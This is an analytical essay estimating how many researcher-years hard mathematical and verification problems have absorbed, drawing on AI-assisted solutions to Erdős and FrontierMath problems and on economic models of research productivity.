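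According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof has passed three independent machine checks. The proof doesn't imply that P differs from NP, but Root.cz also reports that Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away. Varun Kanade of Oxford is more cautious and thinks P versus NP still needs new methods, as 张 reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). 张 also notes that no mathematician has yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand. The complexity theorist who wrote in June that the field had no viable approach might or might not say the same now.

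These results also make the 750 harder to interpret. Someone who spent the 1990s on VP versus VNP may have contributed nothing to P versus NP, or may have done some of the most useful work on it, and we won't know which until there is a proof.

The bigger difficulty is how to count work done by AI agents. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, with several mathematicians coordinating them. That is about 880,000 agent-hours. If each counted as an hour of a researcher's time, the total would be about 520 researcher-years at 1,700 hours each, which is most of the central estimate for 55 years of human work on P versus NP.

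There is no good reason to think that an agent's time converts one to one into a researcher's time. Many of the agents may have repeated each other's work, and each may have worked much faster than a person. Converting by cost gives at least 100 researcher-years, since the computing and electricity cost at least $10 million and a researcher is paid $100,000 a year. Counting only the people involved gives a few researcher-days. For any problem that AI systems have worked on seriously, a total in human researcher-years now omits what could be most of the work, and steady growth in effort of a few per cent a year no longer describes the recent past.

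### Dilution across problems

The conversion creates a puzzle about the survival curves. Suppose each researcher-year spent on a problem has the same small chance *c* of solving it. The hazard rate per calendar year is then *c* times the number of researcher-years people spend on the problem that year. If that number grows by 2% a year, so does the hazard rate.

Over a century or more this makes a large difference. The table compares a constant hazard of 1% a year with a hazard that starts at 0.5% and grows by 2% a year.

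| Years since posed | Still open, constant hazard | Still open, growing hazard | Growing hazard, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 65% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 20% | 3.7% |
| 150 | 22% | 1% | 10% |

Hisano and Sornette could not reject a constant hazard, meaning that an open conjecture is equally likely to be solved in any year, even though the number of mathematicians grew throughout the period they studied. If that likelihood rose with effort, almost no conjecture should stay open for 150 years.

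Dilution could explain this. More mathematicians also pose more conjectures, and if the number of open conjectures grows as fast as the number of people working on them, the effort per conjecture stays flat. In Hisano and Sornette's simulation, each mathematician already poses conjectures at a constant rate, and it would be easy to also divide the mathematicians' effort among the open conjectures.

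1. Let each of *N* mathematicians pose *b* conjectures a year and solve *c* a year, dividing their time evenly among whatever is open.
2. The number of open conjectures then rises by (*b* − *c*) × *N* a year.
3. If *N* grows at rate *g*, the number open settles at (*b* − *c*) × *N* ÷ *g*.
4. Mathematicians solve *cN* conjectures a year. Dividing this by the number open gives each conjecture an annual hazard of *cg* ÷ (*b* − *c*).

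*N* cancels out, so the hazard stays constant however large the field becomes. The ratio *c* ÷ (*b* − *c*) is the number of solved conjectures per open one, so for Hisano and Sornette's trimmed list the formula again gives about 1% a year. A researcher-year can therefore be as productive in 2000 as in 1900 while a typical conjecture still takes just as long to solve.

In this model, the constant hazard also depends on continued growth. If the number of mathematicians stopped rising, they would still pose conjectures faster than they solved them, so each conjecture would get less attention over time. The hazard would fall from 1% to 0.5% over 50 years.

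A different dataset provides some evidence that waiting times have stayed flat. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, collected 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960 and looked at how long each had been open. They found no significant change in these waits over six decades, while the number of publications grew exponentially. If extra researchers had raised each conjecture's chance of being proved in a given year, the waits should have become shorter.

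This is fairly weak support for dilution. Sixty-one conjectures over 60 years would reveal only a large trend, and the sample leaves out conjectures that are still open. The result also fits a different explanation, in which effort per conjecture did rise but each researcher-year achieved less. Kang and colleagues lean towards a similar view. By their measure, which is based on citation networks, about 9% of publications account for 91% of knowledge, and the amount that each new paper adds has been falling. Both explanations predict the same flat trend in waiting times, so telling them apart would require data on how much work each conjecture received.

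Dilution may also have been incomplete, since solutions in Hisano and Sornette's list grew faster than new conjectures.

Dilution applies to the average conjecture, but famous ones may escape it, because a new conjecture in an obscure corner of algebra takes no attention away from a problem with a million-dollar prize. If P versus NP has kept a constant share of a field growing at 4% a year, people now do nine times as much work on it each year as they did in 1971. The total is then about 750 researcher-years, and the hazard should be nine times as high as in 1971 if each researcher-year is equally useful. If its share has instead fallen as fast as the field has grown, people have spent the current 34 researcher-years on it every year. The total is then about 1,850 researcher-years, and the hazard is the same as it was in 1971.

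## How much effort have particular hard problems absorbed?

The 750 researcher-years for P versus NP come from multiplying several uncertain numbers. Some other problems have better figures. A few project teams recorded their work, and for other problems we can reconstruct a rough total from the dates and the people involved. For most problems, though, the best available figure is an expert's guess at how many people have tried.

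### Experts' guesses

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems for testing AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, the mathematicians who contributed the first 14 problems estimated how many people had seriously attempted each problem, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician best placed to solve each problem would have to work full-time for a 50% chance of success. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

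Contributors generally warned that the time estimates were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks they still carry a bit of information because they span such a wide range, which seems reasonable. A problem rated at ten years is probably harder than one rated at a week, but the difference between three months and a year may mean nothing.

Neither guess is an estimate of past effort. The number of attempts leaves out how long each person spent, and the time to a solution is about future work. To get researcher-years from the number of people, we have to assume how long a serious attempt lasts:

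| Mathematicians who seriously tried | One month each | Three months each | One year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.5–1 | 2–4 |
| 5–10 | 0.4–0.8 | 1.3–2.5 | 5–10 |
| 50–100 | 4–8 | 13–25 | 50–100 |

If serious attempts typically last a year or less, even the most popular of these problems has had at most 100 researcher-years of direct work, and most have had far less.

The middle row of the table fits the problem of finding a polynomial whose roots have exactly the symmetries in the Mathieu group M23, a particular set of about ten million. In Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, the contributor guesses that about 100 mathematicians were highly familiar with the problem, that 5–10 had made a serious attempt, and that an expert would need 3–12 months to solve it. Perhaps one in ten or twenty of the people who knew the problem well had seriously tried to solve it, so a headcount of the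 subfield would be a very poor measure of the effort.

We can also check the M23 guesses against each other. Suppose seven people each spent three months on the problem, and every 7.5 months of work has a 50% chance of success. The chance that all 21 months would fail is then 0.5^(21/7.5), or 14%. This is low, but it doesn't show that the guesses were wrong. The seven were presumably not all as well placed as the expert the contributor had in mind, and if any of them had succeeded, the problem would not have been on a list of unsolved problems.

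### Which of these problems have people or AI systems solved?

The problem pages and change log (through 16 September 2026) for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection record several solutions, three of which give some idea of the effort involved.

- GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed it in 2019 and failed to solve it, both then and in several later attempts. Three other models also solved it in later tests, as Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports.
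- A team of mathematicians working with AI found a polynomial for M23. Epoch AI first marked this as a human solution, because one of the team said there was no clear boundary between the human and AI reasoning. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.
- Three people and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of plus and minus signs with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch AI provisionally credits the solution to AI.

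The final step on a hard problem can take very little work, as it did for the Hadamard matrix. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) quotes one of the three people involved, who called the search "weekend fun". If each of them worked two full days, the total is six working days, or about 0.03 researcher-years. This estimate excludes the AI system's work and all earlier research on Hadamard matrices.

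None of these solutions is a good test of the contributors' time estimates, which were for a human expert working alone. The solutions may still help show which problems had received little effort. Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem in July because it wasn't notable enough for the collection. Under Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* criteria, even a problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The hypergraph problem was only about seven years old.

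Epoch AI thinks that at least 10% of the remaining problems, and probably less than 40%, are impossible as stated. In those cases, more researcher-years would never produce the requested object, although they might produce a proof that it doesn't exist.

### Were the old Erdős problems really difficult?

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left a much larger collection of open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started gathering them on a website in 2023. He had found it hard to keep track of which had been solved and which forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open.

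*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on this site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. A problem can therefore be listed as open even if nobody has tried to solve it.

Terence Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems, has warned against treating their age as evidence of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he argues that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. So if an AI system solves a problem that has been open for 50 years, mathematicians had probably never really tried to solve it. Tao estimated in January 2026 that AI tools could solve about 1–2% of the open problems with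 minimal human help.

A large trial by Google DeepMind provides a partial test. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025:

1. The agent's own checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct.
2. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and found that 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct.
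3. Of the 63, 50 answered a misreading or a faulty statement of the problem, which left 13 that answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.
4. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, so only five solutions seemed to be new, and three of those five covered only part of a problem.

The experts thought that none of the five new solutions was worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises. One of the eight older solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that they had answered Erdős's question. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty".

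This supports Tao's view of the 13 problems, but it is much weaker evidence about the other 687. The agent would solve the easy problems first, so we would expect the ones it solved to be easy even if most of the list were very hard. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because it mixes new solutions with old ones that the agent found or rediscovered. Five out of 700 is 0.7%, roughly in line with Tao's estimate.

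A second trial had similar results. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously settled.

### A counterexample to "nobody really tried"

The unit distance conjecture is an Erdős problem that people did try to solve. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n* to a power that approaches 1. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

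In April 2026 Bloom included the conjecture in his list of top ten Erdős problems. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), he wrote the list partly because earlier AI solutions had led some people to think all of Erdős's problems were trivial. About five weeks later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

Adamczewski and Bloom name two other famous problems that AI systems have solved, numbers 146 and 183 on the site. Researchers had already published many papers and partial results on all three. A lack of earlier effort therefore cannot explain every AI solution to an old problem, though there is still no estimate of the researcher-years spent on these three.

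The disproof also shows why such an estimate might be misleading. Bloom comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that the disproof brought deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, into combinatorics, the study of arrangements of objects. Combinatorialists who didn't know those results could have added many more years to the total without getting any closer to solving the problem.

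### How old are the problems that AI systems help to solve?

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) provides a broader sample of ages. Jin, Ke and Sui examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors said that AI had made a substantive contribution to the mathematics. Those papers dealt with 717 named open problems, of which their authors claimed to have fully resolved 510 (71%).

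The year the problem was posed was available for 329 of the 717. Of these, 92 were posed before 2000, including 68 before 1990. The other 72% were less than 27 years old.

Under Hisano and Sornette's best-fitting model, about 55% of open conjectures are less than 27 years old. The problems in the AI-assisted papers seem somewhat younger, but more than half of the records have no date, so the difference could easily be due to which papers happen to mention one.

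The 329 include problems that remain open, so these are not all ages at solution. Jin and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the papers by what their authors claimed, without checking the proofs. The data do show that the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture is unusual. Most of the dated problems in these papers were too recent for their age to suggest great difficulty.

### Epoch's fixed-budget run on 68 open problems

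Most reports of AI solutions leave out the failures, so we can't tell from them how much work a solution took. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this. Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered both significant and difficult. Five AI models each got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. An attempt counted as a success only if the model wrote its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

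GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. At $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
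| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős left. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first *n* powers of two, starting from 1, have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra's disproof shows that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough.

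Counting only successful work can greatly understate the effort spent. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with GPT-6 Astra, but only about $4,600 of that, or 2%, went on the 14 attempts that succeeded. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, the total would pay for 2.2 researcher-years, or about 0.4 per problem solved. The cost of the cheapest disproof of problem 74 would pay for less than an hour of a researcher's time.

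These amounts leave out the cost of developing the model and all the mathematics it had learned. They do include the work of writing each proof in Lean, which can be much harder than writing it for people. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might have found the right argument for one of the other 63 problems but run out of money while formalising it.

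Problem 74 shows why past effort can be a poor predictor of future effort. Bloom had picked it as one of the hardest and most interesting problems on his site, yet all six attempts succeeded, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. They had cautioned that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A large amount of past work may mean that a problem is hard, or that people kept approaching an easy problem in the wrong way.

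By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year would give about 0.17 solutions in three months, roughly a hundredth of the actual number. The 17 solutions were not independent, and AI companies have disclosed little about how much computing such results take. Still, the yearly rate at which human mathematicians solved problems clearly doesn't apply to this list.

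### Projects with recorded or reconstructable totals

Some of the best records of effort come from formal verification projects, in which people write a proof that a computer can check line by line. These projects often have paid staff and a budget.

The best-documented case here is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that proving the kernel correct took about 20 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel, which had about 8,700 lines of C code, took only another 2.2 person-years.

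Of the 20 person-years, 11 went into the proof and 9 into tools, libraries and methods that other projects could use. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. So solving a problem once could cut the effort needed to solve a similar one by 70%, mostly because the next team can reuse the tools and learn from the experience.

The total for the **Kepler conjecture** is less certain. Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computation that the referees could not fully check it. In 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, which he estimated would take 20 person-years. The team finished in August 2014, and the resulting paper, *A formal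 proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017), has 22 authors.

The 20 person-years often quoted for Flyspeck is a forecast from the beginning of the project, not a measurement. It is plausible, since it would mean an average of 1.7 people working full-time for nearly 12 years, or slightly less than one year per author. It covers only the formal proof and excludes the work of finding the original proof and of everyone who tried before Hales.

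We have to reconstruct the total researcher-years spent on the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers, and the classification is a complete list of them. Most of the work took place between 1955 and 1983, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the last major known gap in 2004. Mathematicians usually put the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages by about 100 authors.

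If each author worked on the problem for 5 to 20 years and gave it 40% of their working time, the total would be 200 to 800 researcher-years. The page count gives a similar range, 200 to 750, if a full-time researcher produces 20 to 50 pages of difficult mathematics a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the time per author and the pages per year are both assumptions, but a total of several hundred researcher-years seems likely. The average time per author is especially hard to guess because a few authors probably did much more than the rest.

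**Fermat's Last Theorem** seems the easiest case to estimate, because one person did most of the final work. Andrew Wiles started in the late summer of 1986, as soon as he learned of a result by Ken Ribet, according to his introduction to *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995). He announced a proof in June 1993, which is where the often-quoted figure of seven years comes from. The proof had a gap, which Wiles repaired with help from Richard Taylor in September 1994, eight years after he started. If Wiles spent 60% to 100% of his working time on the proof, and Taylor spent most of 1994 on it, the total is about 5 to 9 researcher-years.

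This was only the last part of the work. Ribet had just proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. Without that result, Wiles's strategy would not have worked. He also used methods that Barry Mazur, Victor Kolyvagin, Matthias Flach and many others had developed for different purposes. It is unclear how much of this earlier work to count toward Fermat's Last Theorem, since leaving it all out would greatly understate the effort and including it all would take in a large part of modern number theory.

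The failed attempts are missing too. Suppose the equivalent of ten people were working full-time on Fermat's Last Theorem just before Wiles solved it, and that this number had grown by 2% a year since 1637. The total effort would be about 500 researcher-years, and Wiles and Taylor's work would be between 1% and 2% of that. Ten is only illustrative, but with any similar number, most of the effort doesn't appear in the final proof.

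### Effort per calendar year

The table lists these cases alongside the P versus NP estimate. Calendar years are the length of the project for the four projects, and the time since someone posed the problem for the other three.

| Problem | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Researcher-years per calendar year | How we get the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten Erdős problem | 50, for example | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Inference from an easy solution and little literature |
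| Brian and Larson's hypergraph problem | 7 | 0.2–1 | 0.03–0.14 | Two known people, assuming 1–6 months each |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles and Taylor only | 8 | 5–9 | 0.6–1.1 | Reconstruction from dates, assuming share of time |
| Kepler conjecture, formal proof only | 12 | 20 | 1.7 | Forecast at the start of the project |
| seL4, proof and tools | About 4 | 20 | 5 | The project's own report |
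| Classification of finite simple groups | 49 | 200–800 | 4–16 | Reconstruction from authors and pages |
| P versus NP | 55 | 750 (100–5,000) | 14 (2–90) | Size of the field and a guessed attention share |

No single rate converts a problem's age into researcher-years. At the middle of each range, the amount of work per calendar year differs by a factor of more than 200 between the hypergraph problem and P versus NP, and including forgotten problems would widen the spread. Even among the four projects, where people were definitely working the whole time, it varies by a factor of about ten.

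The four projects are also a poor guide to what an unsolved problem will need, since we know about them only because they succeeded. Their totals mostly leave out other people's failed attempts and the theory that the successful team borrowed. Wiles and Taylor's work, spread over the 358 years that Fermat's Last Theorem was open, comes to 0.02 researcher-years per year, or about four working days a year, which is certainly far less than people spent on it.

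## Do more researchers shorten the wait?

An effort-based prior, in which the chance of a solution depends on researcher-years, only works if researchers and years are roughly interchangeable. If 100 people get only ten times as much done in a year as one person, the researcher-year total greatly overstates the chance of solving a problem that many people work on at once.

### Jones's research equation

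Economists have studied this for decades, because theories of economic growth have to say what extra researchers achieve. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model that many of them still use. Its research equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

- *A* is the stock of knowledge, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount of knowledge that people add to it per year.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
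- The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, because they repeat each other's work or race for the same discovery. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing.
- The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if past discoveries make the next ones easier, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.
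- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

With λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers make √10, or 3.2, times as much progress per year. Suppose that a problem needs a fixed amount of progress, and ignore the effect of growing knowledge for the moment. The wait is then proportional to 1/*L*^λ, which gives the following:

| λ | Progress with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to halve the wait | Total researcher-years when the wait is halved |
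|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 2 times | Same as before |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 0 | Same as before | No number is enough | – |

Researcher-years are interchangeable only in the first row. With λ = 0.5, one person working for 100 years makes ten times as much progress as 100 people working for one year.

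The value of φ matters more in the long run. In a 1990 model by Paul Romer, φ is effectively 1, so a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Jones argued that this doesn't fit the record of industrial countries, where research effort rose a lot and growth did not speed up. If φ is below 1, knowledge can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. When that number grows by *n* a year, knowledge eventually grows by λ*n*/(1 − φ) a year. For example, with λ = 0.5, φ = 0 and 4% more researchers every year, knowledge grows by 2% a year. Jones's 2022 paper *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* still ties long-run economic growth to the growth rate of research effort.

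If the number of researchers in this example stopped rising, they would keep adding the same amount of knowledge every year, but that amount would shrink towards zero as a percentage of everything known. So "growth is slowing" can be true of a field that solves as many problems per year as it always did.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of research productivity. It counts "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million when that wage is $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, regardless of its actual headcount. Research productivity is the growth rate of whatever the researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of effective researchers.

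| What grew | Period | Growth rate | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a computer chip | 1971 to 2014 | Steady, about 35% a year | 18 times |
| Yields of major US crops | 1969 to 2009 | Steady, about 1.5% a year | 6 to 24 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s to 2000s | Slowed | About 20 times |

In the US economy, research effort grew by 4.3% a year, or 20-fold over 70 years. Economic growth slowed by about half in the same period, so growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 41. This means research productivity fell by about 5.3% a year, halving every 13 years. The US would therefore need to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth.

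In Jones's equation, growth per researcher can fall because there are more researchers (if λ is below 1) or because there is more knowledge (if φ is below 1). We can't tell which from the trend alone, so it doesn't show that extra researchers don't help. In a 2018 interview, Romer accepted that Jones was right about diminishing returns, but he too left open whether they come from expanding research too fast or from running out of easy discoveries.

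The length of the wait depends heavily on λ. Suppose the chip industry in 2014 had the knowledge it actually had, but only as many researchers as in 1971, an eighteenth of the real number. If λ is 1, the next doubling of transistors would have taken 36 years instead of two. If λ is 0.5, it would have taken about eight years, and if λ is 0, still two. All three values of λ are consistent with the 18-fold increase in researchers that Bloom and colleagues found.

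Estimating λ requires comparing places or periods with similar knowledge but different amounts of research. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled many such estimates. According to the survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), it found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research inputs, while a companion analysis found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. The first result suggests that λ is well below 1 for research in general.

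I would not carry this over to any one problem with much confidence, though.

The underlying studies measure patents or economic productivity across whole firms and countries, where new researchers can spread out over thousands of topics. Researchers working on a single theorem have less room to spread out, so λ could be lower for them.

### What the critics say

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) argues that the result depends on what counts as an idea. With the same data, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose by a factor of about 64,000 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips and crops, but for medicine they count added years of life, because life expectancy tends to rise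 in a straight line.

The critics also object to using total factor productivity to measure innovation across the whole economy. It measures how much an economy produces relative to its labour and capital. In the US it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Since it fell while chips improved so much, it must reflect a lot besides research.

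Output per researcher will also fall if the most able people enter a field first, or later leave for a more fashionable one, even when nobody is duplicating work and ideas are no harder to find. Weighting researchers by their pay is supposed to correct for differences in ability, but pay varies far less than ability does. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate.

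Guzey and colleagues show that a few such adjustments could eliminate the 18-fold increase for chips. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the increase to 8-fold, a correction that Bloom and colleagues make themselves. The other adjustments are hypothetical, and Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is about exponential growth, which now takes much more research to sustain. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from their paper about hard problems. For a conjecture, we need to know how much another researcher-year adds to its chance of being solved, not how much research would keep the number of proved theorems growing by a fixed percentage a year.

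Direct counts of ideas are more encouraging. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks US firms' patents over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input has been rising. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier version of the work, puts the increase at 50% since 1977, though the ratio varies too much between firms to be sure that it rose at all. The number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of research. On this view, firms still find ideas at the old rate but have become worse at turning them into growth.

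EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding many researchers, human or AI, should restore growth if the only constraint is that each researcher achieves less, but not if the constraint lies in markets. Resolving a conjecture doesn't require customers, so the patent results are mostly good news for theoretical problems.

They still don't establish that λ is close to 1. Firms may file more patents for the same work. A firm that doubles its research may also win patents that a rival would otherwise have won, so the return to one firm can be much larger than the return to everyone together. Growing knowledge may also have made up for crowding. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* similarly argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and the growth rate depends on the balance.

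### If knowledge grows in a straight line

Kang and colleagues report the most pessimistic numbers. Their finding of flat waiting times for 61 proved conjectures was a side result of a much larger study of citations among 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. Their index of knowledge grew roughly linearly while the number of publications grew exponentially. They found the same pattern in 292 separate subjects, with occasional changes of slope around major breakthroughs.

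In Jones's equation, if the number of researchers grows exponentially and λ is above zero, knowledge must eventually grow exponentially too, even if φ is strongly negative. A trend that stayed linear forever would therefore mean that λ is zero and that the extra researchers made no difference.

The linear trend may come partly from the choice of unit. The index is the difference between two entropies, which measure information in bits and tend to grow with the logarithm of a network's size. When a network grows exponentially, the logarithm of its size grows linearly. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it ignores what the papers say. Setting λ to zero on this evidence would be unwise.

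### Ten people, each with a 30-year approach

Problems that nobody yet knows how to attack may also differ from the average across a whole economy. Some people in AI alignment argue that researchers on such problems can't combine their efforts, because each has their own idea of what a solution would look like, and the ideas are too different, or too hard to communicate, for one person to finish another's work.

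In the simplest model, a researcher solves the problem in 30 years whichever approach they take. Ten researchers with ten different approaches would each solve it in 30 years, so the total effort would rise from 30 researcher-years to 300 without shortening the wait.

The conclusion depends heavily on the word "every". Suppose instead that the times are random and exponentially distributed, with an average of 30 years. Each approach then has a constant hazard rate of 1/30 a year. If ten people work independently, their hazard rates add up to 10/30, so the expected wait for the first success is 30/10, or three years. The expected effort is 10 × 3 = 30 researcher-years, the same as for one person working alone, so researcher-years are interchangeable.

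Both models assume ten people who never help each other, and they differ only in how much luck is involved. With fixed times nobody can get lucky, but with exponentially distributed times at least one of the ten will probably be very lucky.

Both extremes are unrealistic, since a serious approach can hardly succeed immediately and nobody knows in advance that it will take exactly 30 years, so the table adds two intermediate cases. The last column gives the value of λ that would produce the same speed-up from ten times as many people.

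| Time that each approach takes | Expected wait, one person | Expected wait, ten people | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 0 |
| 20 years of groundwork, then an exponential wait averaging 10 years | 30 years | 21 years | 0.15 |
| Ten steps in order, each an exponential wait averaging 3 years | 30 years | 17 years | 0.24 |
| A single exponential wait averaging 30 years | 30 years | 3 years | 1 |

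So ten independent attempts help a lot when success depends on one unpredictable insight, and much less when it depends on a long series of steps. The steps are serial work, which people must do in order. But the work within each step may be parallel, meaning that people can divide it up and do it at the same time. If so, the wait is shorter than the table shows.

The benefit of trying ten approaches also depends on how independent they are. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together and count as closer to one attempt than ten.

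The model with fixed times also leaves out the possibility that an approach never works. Suppose each approach takes exactly 30 years but has only a 10% chance of working. One researcher then has a 10% chance of success after 30 years, while ten researchers with independent approaches have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The extra nine can't produce a solution any sooner, but they make it far more likely that there will be one after 30 years. They are therefore worth having if the goal is to solve the problem by a deadline more than 30 years away.

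### Do larger fields explore more?

All of this assumes that ten times as many people means ten times as many approaches, which people who work on alignment dispute.

The argument for growing the field is that it has few research agendas, and more people would produce more of them, raising the odds that one is right. Similarly, cities tend to be more inventive than small towns, and more startups seem unlikely to reduce innovation.

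Sceptics reply that large groups push their members to conform. Large companies are usually less innovative than small ones, and a company assigns its best people to a hard technical problem rather than ten thousand people. Most newcomers to alignment need mentors and structure, so they join an existing agenda, and teaching them takes up the time of the researchers most likely to find a new one. Startups can roughly judge their success by whether they make money. A large field with no such test may compete over something easier to measure, as psychologists did with statistical significance.

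One sceptic thought that the number of promising new agendas in alignment had fallen over five years of rapid growth in the field. If this is true, there are other possible explanations. The first people to enter an odd new field may be unusually talented, newcomers may defer too much to authority, or experienced researchers may have become so pessimistic that every new idea looks bad to them.

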